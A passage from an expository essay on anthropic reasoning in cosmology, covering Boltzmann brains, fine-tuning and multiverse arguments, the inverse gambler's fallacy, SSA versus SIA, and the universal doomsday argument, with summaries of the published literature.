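*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) replies that this would end experimental science. Suppose two theories predict different likely results for an experiment, but the universe contains so many laboratories that every result occurs in some of them by chance. Both theories then predict that our data exist somewhere, so no result could rule out either one. Building a second laboratory would make the experiment less conclusive. Hartle and Srednicki accept something close to this, since in their own model of a universe with many cycles, the data stop distinguishing between theories once there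 are enough cycles.

The reply shows that experimenters need some assumption of typicality, but they only have to assume that they are typical of people who perform the same experiment. This assumption does not involve brains in empty space. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) claims that anyone can find evidence in a few minutes that they are typical, by comparing personal data with figures for the world's population. The comparison shows only that the person is a fairly ordinary human. The paper relies on a thought experiment to extend the result to observers on other worlds.

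Hartle and Srednicki took a more moderate position in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009). They combine each theory with an explicit assumption about which of the many observers with our data we are likely to be, and test the two together. If we assume that we live close to a Big Bang, a theory of an eternal universe can make predictions again, and successful predictions then support the assumption. Typicality is one of several possible assumptions, and Page's conclusion follows only if we adopt it.

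### Cognitive instability

Carroll agrees that the usual argument from typicality is not quite right, but he still thinks we should reject theories dominated by Boltzmann brains. He is concerned with fluctuations that match us exactly, down to the memory of having studied cosmology, so we cannot use our orderly experience to rule out being one of them. If a theory implies that they vastly outnumber ordinary people, anyone who believes it should conclude that her memories of telescope data are probably random and unrelated to the sky. But those data were her reason for believing the theory. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable because they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

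The forum post *Boltzmann brains like doomsday require no explaining* considers testing whether someone is a Boltzmann brain by waiting a few seconds, since most Boltzmann brains would fall apart. The post also notes the problem with this test, that a brain could form with a false memory of having just passed it.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, points out that confidence in not being a Boltzmann brain seems unstable too. If you trust your memories, you should trust the cosmological evidence, which may support a theory on which most of your duplicates are Boltzmann brains. Carroll responds by rejecting the theory and continuing to trust the memories. This is a sensible policy for doing science, but it isn't evidence that the universe lacks such brains, because a universe could be full of them even if no one were in a position to believe it.

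Carroll's argument also assumes that a person should divide her confidence about who she is evenly among identical observers. Without that, she cannot get from "most observers in my exact state are brains" to "I am probably a brain". This assumption is much weaker than counting oneself typical of all observers, but Hartle and Srednicki's later approach allows someone to reject even this. *Realism about the external world* (2026) makes the general point that physics alone does not fix a degree of belief here, and that the principle which does must come from outside physics. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, accepts that the theories are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. That returns the dispute to whether we may treat our observations as a random draw.

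### Do the brains form at all?

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack avoid the dispute by arguing in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014) that an accelerating universe need not produce any brains. Physicists use "fluctuation" for two different things. An electron in an atom has no definite position, so repeated measurements give scattered results, but between measurements the electron does not jump around and its state stays the same. The molecules of a gas do move, and could in time arrange themselves into a brain. Empty de Sitter space resembles the electron, since it settles into a quantum state that never changes. A detector placed there would register particles, but there is no detector. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing splits the state into branches, so no branch contains a brain.

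This only works if the universe can settle down completely, which requires an infinite number of possible quantum states. *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) concedes that if the space inside the horizon is the whole system and no lower-energy vacuum is available, the number of states is finite and brains will form. Carroll also acknowledges an objection based on work by the physicist Seth Lloyd. If an event "happens" whenever it belongs to some consistent history that one can extract from the quantum state, then brains occur in almost any universe, even a flat, empty one at zero temperature. The proposal would be the most satisfying answer if it held, because it needs no rule about typicality, but it depends on a theory of quantum gravity that does not yet exist.

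Gott, whose doomsday formula Poundstone defends, reached a similar conclusion without giving up typicality. In *Boltzmann Brains*, Gott (2008) notes that observers moving relative to one another detect different particles in the horizon's radiation and so would see different brains. He argues that the only real particles are those a material detector picks up, and therefore that he might see a Boltzmann brain but could not be one. Without an argument like this, the principle behind his formula would imply that he probably was a Boltzmann brain.

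### Bostrom's reference class

Gott also disagrees with Page about what we are a random sample of. Page proposed sampling from all conscious perceptions, and Gott replied that he would then have to wonder why he was not one of the world's 10¹⁵ ants. Gott counts only observers intelligent enough to ask the question.

Bostrom uses this freedom to reject theories full of freak observers without accepting the doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he says that SSA leads to the doomsday argument if the reference class includes every observer. He later refines SSA to apply to observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets different moments belong to different reference classes.

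Suppose one theory predicts that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin and another predicts 3.1. In a large enough universe, some deluded observer will measure 2.7 whichever theory is true. If the reference class contained only people with exactly our evidence, both theories would fit that evidence equally well, which is the problem Hartle and Srednicki's critics raised. Bostrom's class therefore has to include people who measure something different. If the second theory were true, most people in the class would measure 3.1, so our measurement of 2.7 favours the first.

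The doomsday argument requires a different comparison, between people born early and people born late. If people who know they were born early form their own reference class, everyone in it has an early birth rank whether or not humanity ends soon, so the rank is not evidence either way. Poundstone reports that Bostrom does not think birth rank justifies raising the estimated risk of early extinction, and that he puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at about three in four.

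This is consistent, but it puts a person in the same class as a hallucinating brain trillions of years from now and excludes her own great-grandchildren. Bostrom can reply that classes should depend on what people believe about their situation. A brain that wrongly believes it is living in the twenty-first century resembles us in that respect, while our descendants will know they came later. This reply covers only brains coherent enough to have beliefs about the date, and Page's argument relies mostly on brains too scrambled to have any. For that argument to work, Bostrom would have to include the scrambled brains as well, and he could exclude them under his constraints on the reference class.

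## Fine-tuning and the multiverse

Given enough time, a Boltzmann brain could form in otherwise empty space, but life that evolves needs atoms, stars and planets. These seem to depend on the physical constants having roughly their actual values. Some physicists and philosophers take this fine-tuning as evidence that our universe is one of many.

### The fine-structure constant

A Goodreads reviewer of Poundstone's book jokes that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 1/137 instead of 42. The fraction 1/137 is approximately the fine-structure constant, α, which measures how strongly charged particles such as electrons interact with light. Discover's *Is Our Universe a Big Schrödinger's Cat* gives the more precise value of 1/137.035999 and quotes Feynman calling it "one of the greatest damn mysteries of physics". The science blog Skeptophilia points out that α is a pure number,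 so its value does not depend on the choice of units.

In a hydrogen atom, the electron's typical speed is α times the speed of light. The atom's width is proportional to 1/α, and the energy needed to pull it apart is proportional to α². If α doubled and nothing else changed, hydrogen atoms would be half as wide and take four times as much energy to pull apart.

Stars are more sensitive to changes in the fine-structure constant, α. Atomic nuclei carry positive charges and repel one another, so a larger α would make fusion harder and the heaviest nuclei less stable. Stars make carbon by fusing three helium nuclei, which happens quickly only because the carbon nucleus has an energy level in almost exactly the right place. Changing α by more than a few percent could move that level enough to leave the universe short of carbon or oxygen.

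Bostrom gives another example in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. The early universe would soon have collapsed if it had expanded slightly more slowly, and it would now contain only thin hydrogen gas if it had expanded slightly faster. He adds that current physics has about twenty numbers that physicists can only measure, and that a later theory might explain some of them.

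A narrow range of values suitable for life does not by itself show that life was improbable. That also depends on how likely each value was, and physicists have only one universe to observe. The arguments below assume that such probabilities make sense.

### Inflation and bubble universes

*The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) uses an old astronomical puzzle to explain why tuning makes scientists suspicious. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. A model with the Earth at the centre needs a special arrangement to produce this, but it follows automatically if the planets orbit the Sun. The special arrangement was a reason to look for a better model, though it did not prove the older one wrong.

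Cosmologists had a similar reason to propose inflation. Space can curve like the surface of a ball, curve like a saddle or be flat, depending on how much matter and energy it contains. In an ordinary expanding universe, any slight curvature becomes more noticeable with time. For space to look as flat as it does today, the density one second after the Big Bang had to match a critical value to about one part in 10¹⁵.

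According to the theory of inflation, space doubled in size about eighty times or more in a tiny fraction of a second. A patch of a balloon looks flatter as the balloon grows, and the part of space we can see looks flat for the same reason. Distant regions separated faster than light could travel between them because the space between them was growing, but nothing overtook a beam of light.

In many versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere. The energy that drives it decays at random, like a radioactive atom. Wherever this energy decays, a bubble of ordinary space forms and fills with hot matter, and we would see the start of our bubble as the Big Bang. The space between bubbles keeps inflating, making room for more. If the constants can settle at different values in different bubbles, the result is a multiverse. Siegfried (2002), in *Strange Matters*, reports hearing this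 from the cosmologist Andrei Linde and describes it as a "megafroth of cosmic carbonation". Carroll calls the scenario "very speculative" on his blog, Preposterous Universe.

Poundstone covers much of this, according to readers. One on Goodreads says he describes our universe as an expanding bubble, perhaps one of infinitely many, with no way to see from one to another. Another, on The StoryGraph, says he notes that slightly different physics would rule out life, then suggests that we live in a multiverse. Leon says Poundstone presents the multiverse as a response to the idea that the universe was made for intelligent beings.

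The multiverse response to fine-tuning relies on an observer selection effect, which Poundstone illustrates with the stock market. Most stocks do badly, and the median stock on the three main American exchanges lasted barely seven years. Indexes such as the S&P 500 drop the losers, so anyone who looks only at an index sees winners. Poundstone compares the indexes to Eddington's fishing net, which catches only fish too big to slip through its holes. In a multiverse, observers likewise see only universes that permit life.

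### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Suppose that any given universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permitting life. If there is only one universe, the probability of life is 0.001. If there are 1,000 universes and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one permits life is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Life is therefore about 630 times as probable with 1,000 universes as with one. Someone who initially gave the multiverse a 1 percent chance should apparently raise that to about 86 percent.

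The philosopher Ian Hacking thinks this kind of reasoning can involve an "inverse gambler's fallacy". A gambler enters a room just as someone rolls a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. That is a mistake, because this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six no matter how many rolls came before it.

White's objection, which also came up in the debate over quantum suicide, applies the same point to multiverses in general. He adds that we should not replace the specific evidence that *this* universe permits life with the vaguer fact that *some* universe does. If you knew only that somebody was sick, you might suspect that Adam got drunk last night, but knowing that you are the sick one gives you no reason to suspect it.

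Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, agree that we cannot simply ignore the specific evidence, and show that doing so has strange results. Suppose you think there is a one in a million chance that 10¹⁰⁰ universes exist, and you then read a 410-page book of random letters. The probability that someone, somewhere, reads exactly that book is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as high if the multiverse exists. If you consider only that someone reads it, then reading this book, or almost any other, should make you practically certain of the multiverse.

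### The firing squad and the gambler outside the door

Leslie replies to Hacking with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could say there is nothing to explain, since he would not be wondering about it if they had hit him. Leslie thinks he should look for an explanation. The marksmen may have meant to miss, or so many executions may have been taking place that somebody was likely to survive.

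The firing-squad story shows that a selection effect does not remove the need for an explanation. It is less effective against White, because other executions do not make this prisoner's marksmen any more likely to miss. The prisoner also existed before anyone fired, but none of us existed before our universe did.

Hacking's gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was, but nobody can see a universe without observers, so Bostrom changes the example. In his version, the gambler has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. He has a 1 in 36 chance of getting in if there is only one roll, but he almost certainly will if there are hundreds. Once inside, he has good reason to think there have been many rolls.

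White answers that we were not waiting like spirits to enter whichever universe turned out to be suitable. Isaacs and colleagues quote him as saying that other rolls are evidence only if they "make it more likely that I would observe this".

In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley (2012) tries to show that fine-tuning is evidence for a multiverse, using the example of an urn that contains one ball or two, depending on a coin toss. Two balls would be one large and one small, while a second toss decides the size of a single ball. You shake the urn and a small ball comes out. If the hole is big enough for either size, the probability of this was 1/2 in both cases, so you learn nothing about the number of balls. If only small balls fit through the hole, the probability was 1/2 with one ball and 1 with two, so the evidence favours two balls. Small balls correspond to universes that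 permit life, the only ones observers can see.

Bradley models the doomsday argument with an urn that certainly contains a small ball and may also contain a large one. Either ball can come out. The small ball stands for someone born early, who exists whether or not anyone is born later.

| | Fine-tuning | Doomsday argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Whether a small ball exists | Whether a large ball exists too |
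| Which balls can come out | Only small ones | Either size |
| Chance of seeing a small ball if there is one ball | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing a small ball if there are two balls | 1 | 1/2 |
| Conclusion | More universes | Fewer people |

A universe could permit life without containing us, so Bradley also drops the assumption that we would certainly observe any suitable universe. Let b be the chance that a universe permits life, and s the chance that we exist if exactly one does. With one universe, the probability that we observe a life-permitting universe is sb. With two universes it is

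sb + sb(1 − b),

even if a second suitable universe does not improve our chances once there is already one. This is always greater than sb.

Including the extra term means assuming that we could have existed in the second universe, which White would deny. Bradley replies that even if we could exist only in this universe, having more universes makes it more likely that this one is among them. This is a reasonable answer, because we have also learned that our universe exists, which White takes for granted. But Bradley defends the doomsday argument and rejects SIA, so he needs to explain why extra universes make our existence more likely when extra people do not.

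Isaacs and colleagues compare three leading theories of self-locating evidence and find that, on all three, life in our universe is evidence for a multiverse. White's intuition that other universes are irrelevant is therefore hard to build into a general theory. On one of the three, however, fine-tuning adds nothing to the evidence we already have from being alive.

### Where typicality matters

The argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse works even if we are the least typical observers of all, provided that we could only find ourselves where life is possible and that more universes gave us more chances to exist. The doomsday argument also needs an assumption about which human we might have been. Bradley notes that any chance of having been born later is enough to shift the odds towards fewer people. But the size of the shift depends on typicality, and Olum's figure of 1,000 to 1 follows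 only if every birth rank was equally likely.

Physicists need to assume that we are typical observers if they want to use a multiverse to predict the value of a constant. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg argued that galaxies could not form if the cosmological constant were too large. A typical observer should therefore measure a value below that limit, but probably not vastly below it. The accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers discovered in 1998, fitted this prediction reasonably well. If inflation goes on for ever, though, every kind of bubble universe occurs infinitely many times. The proportion of observers who measure a given value then depends on how one counts them, and cosmologists have not agreed on a method.

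### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA cancels the doomsday shift by favouring hypotheses with more observers, and it also favours theories of the universe with more observers. A set of 1,000 universes has 1,000 times as many expected observers as one universe, whether each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permitting life or is certain to permit it. Under SIA, merely being alive therefore favours the multiverse by 1,000 to 1, and learning that the constants are fine-tuned does not change this.

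Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, and considerations of "super-duper symmetry" favour neither. The universe is finite under both theories, but it contains a trillion trillion observers under the first and a trillion trillion trillion under the second. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will rule one out when a presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, arguing that the second theory is about a trillion times as likely to be true. Even if an experiment then favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still prefer the larger by a million to one.

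Olum thinks the philosopher is right if the two theories are equally plausible before anyone counts observers. If both sizes of universe existed under a single accepted theory, nearly all observers would live in the large ones, so anyone should expect to be in a large one. Olum sees no reason to treat possible observers differently from actual ones.

He also argues that rejecting SIA has an odd consequence. Suppose God creates ten billion people if a coin lands tails and some smaller number N if it lands heads. Without SIA, the probability you give to heads before learning your room number is 1/2 whether N is a million, a hundred or one, but it drops to zero when N is zero, because you could not exist if the coin had landed heads. With SIA, the probability falls smoothly as N gets smaller.

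SIA can also stop a successful prediction from favouring a theory. Leslie's example is a proposal by the astronomer Leonid Marochnik that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of a galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms turn. The Sun is near that distance. The rival theory is that planets form everywhere. Olum says that if the two seemed equally plausible at first, SIA should make us strongly favour the rival, and the Sun's position then only brings the odds back to even. He admits that this is "quite counterintuitive".

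Olum himself raises the most serious difficulty. He imagines a crank who claims that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". Under SIA, the crank is probably right unless his theory's starting probability is less than 1 in 10^(10^100). Olum compares him to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, and would still refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so they must become more doubtful as the promise grows. Perhaps a theory's starting probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. The philosopher would then be wrong, and we would have to judge the two theories on their merits.

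That would rescue the physicists' experiment but also remove SIA's preference for larger populations. If Olum applied the same penalty to predictions about humanity, the doomsday shift would return. He could distinguish the two cases by saying that a large human population would result from ordinary causes, such as space travel, whereas the crank's planets are an arbitrary invention. That distinction does not explain why the larger universe in Bostrom's story should be penalized, since it is not arbitrary either.

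Gerig replies that SSA produces presumptuous philosophers too, in a case much like Hartle and Srednicki's Jovians. Suppose two equally good theories imply different populations for an extinct alien civilisation, one a trillion trillion and the other a trillion trillion trillion. If the aliens belong to our reference class, SSA favours the smaller figure by about a trillion to one. SIA cancels this preference. Bostrom could avoid the preference by leaving the aliens out of the reference class, but he would need a reason for excluding them.

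### Universal doomsday

Bostrom accepts that if there are many civilisations besides ours, some short-lived and some long-lived, most people belong to the long-lived ones. We should then have expected to be in one of those, which cancels the doomsday argument's shift towards early extinction. Olum finds it strange that humanity's prospects should depend on civilisations we can never contact. The cancellation also depends on our knowing what proportion of civilisations last a long time. In the universal doomsday argument, our early birth rank is evidence about that proportion.

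Joshua Knobe, Olum and the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin proposed the argument in 2006. Gerig accepts their conclusion but thinks they confused the chance that a randomly chosen civilisation dies young with the chance that ours does. In his story about God and the Devil, he instead compares theories about how often civilisations survive.

Let f be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, and suppose that these have R times as many people as the others. Every civilisation that gets as far as ours has exactly one person with your birth rank. The probability that a random person has that rank is therefore proportional to

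1/(1 + f(R − 1)).

If R is 1,000, your birth rank is 1,000 times as probable when no civilisation lasts long as when all of them do. Gerig considers only these two extremes in his story, which is why he is almost certain that civilisations die young.

The result is milder if f can take any value. Suppose every f between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, so humanity starts with a 50 percent chance of a long future. With R at 1,000, your birth rank reduces this to about 14 percent. In Olum's example with a single civilisation, the same starting chance falls to 0.1 percent. The results differ because most people alive at our stage can still belong to long-lived civilisations if f is moderately high. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin developed the calculation further in *Universal Doomsday* (2013) and also concluded that our prospects are less bleak than in the traditional argument.

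SIA would seem to cancel this shift too. Gerig avoids the cancellation by supposing that every possible person already exists somewhere, which requires the number of possible people to be finite. He suggests 2^(10^15), based on the possible connections in a human brain, and acknowledges that the argument fails if there are always far fewer actual people than that. An infinite universe, which eternal inflation would provide, would also prevent the cancellation, because the number of observers would be infinite whether civilisations are short-lived or long-lived, leaving no larger total for SIA to favour.

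*Apocalypse Now?* instead holds the total number of observers fixed. Suppose twenty balls are either spread over five urns, with three to five balls in each, or all in one urn. The balls in each urn are numbered from 1. If you draw a ball at random and it is numbered 3, the five urns are five times as probable, because they contain five balls with that number instead of one. Treating urns as civilisations gives each possible total population N a probability proportional to 1/N², as in Gott's rule. The paper puts the resulting risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent over a century.

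If we hold the total number of observers fixed, a universe with larger civilisations must have fewer of them, and it is hard to see why it should. The number of civilisations presumably depends on how many planets produce intelligent life, which happens before anyone knows how long each civilisation will last. If we hold the number of civilisations fixed instead, and it is finite, larger civilisations mean more observers in total, and the ordinary version of SIA cancels the shift.

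Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, argues that such disagreements arise because people do not distinguish between being in a set of worlds and being picked from it. Suppose a prison has two full cellblocks, one with two cells and the other with six. If you are a prisoner in cell 2, you are equally likely to be in either block, since each has one such cell. But if a warden randomly picks a block and then a prisoner from it, and that prisoner is in cell 2, the chance that the block is the small one is 3/4. This is because the warden had a 1 in 2 chance of picking the prisoner in cell 2 from the small block, but only a 1 in 6 chance from the large one.

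Garisto compares the doomsday shift to the warden's case and concludes that the shift requires assumptions he finds "somewhat unreasonable". He calls SIA a "kludge factor" because it adds the same weight for population however the observer was selected. If short-lived and long-lived civilisations both exist in known proportions, we are like the prisoner, and our birth rank does not change our prospects. Universal doomsday compares rival theories about those proportions, only one of which can be true. In that respect it is closer to the warden's case, although no warden picked us. Garisto's distinction does not settle whether a universe with more people was more likely to include us.
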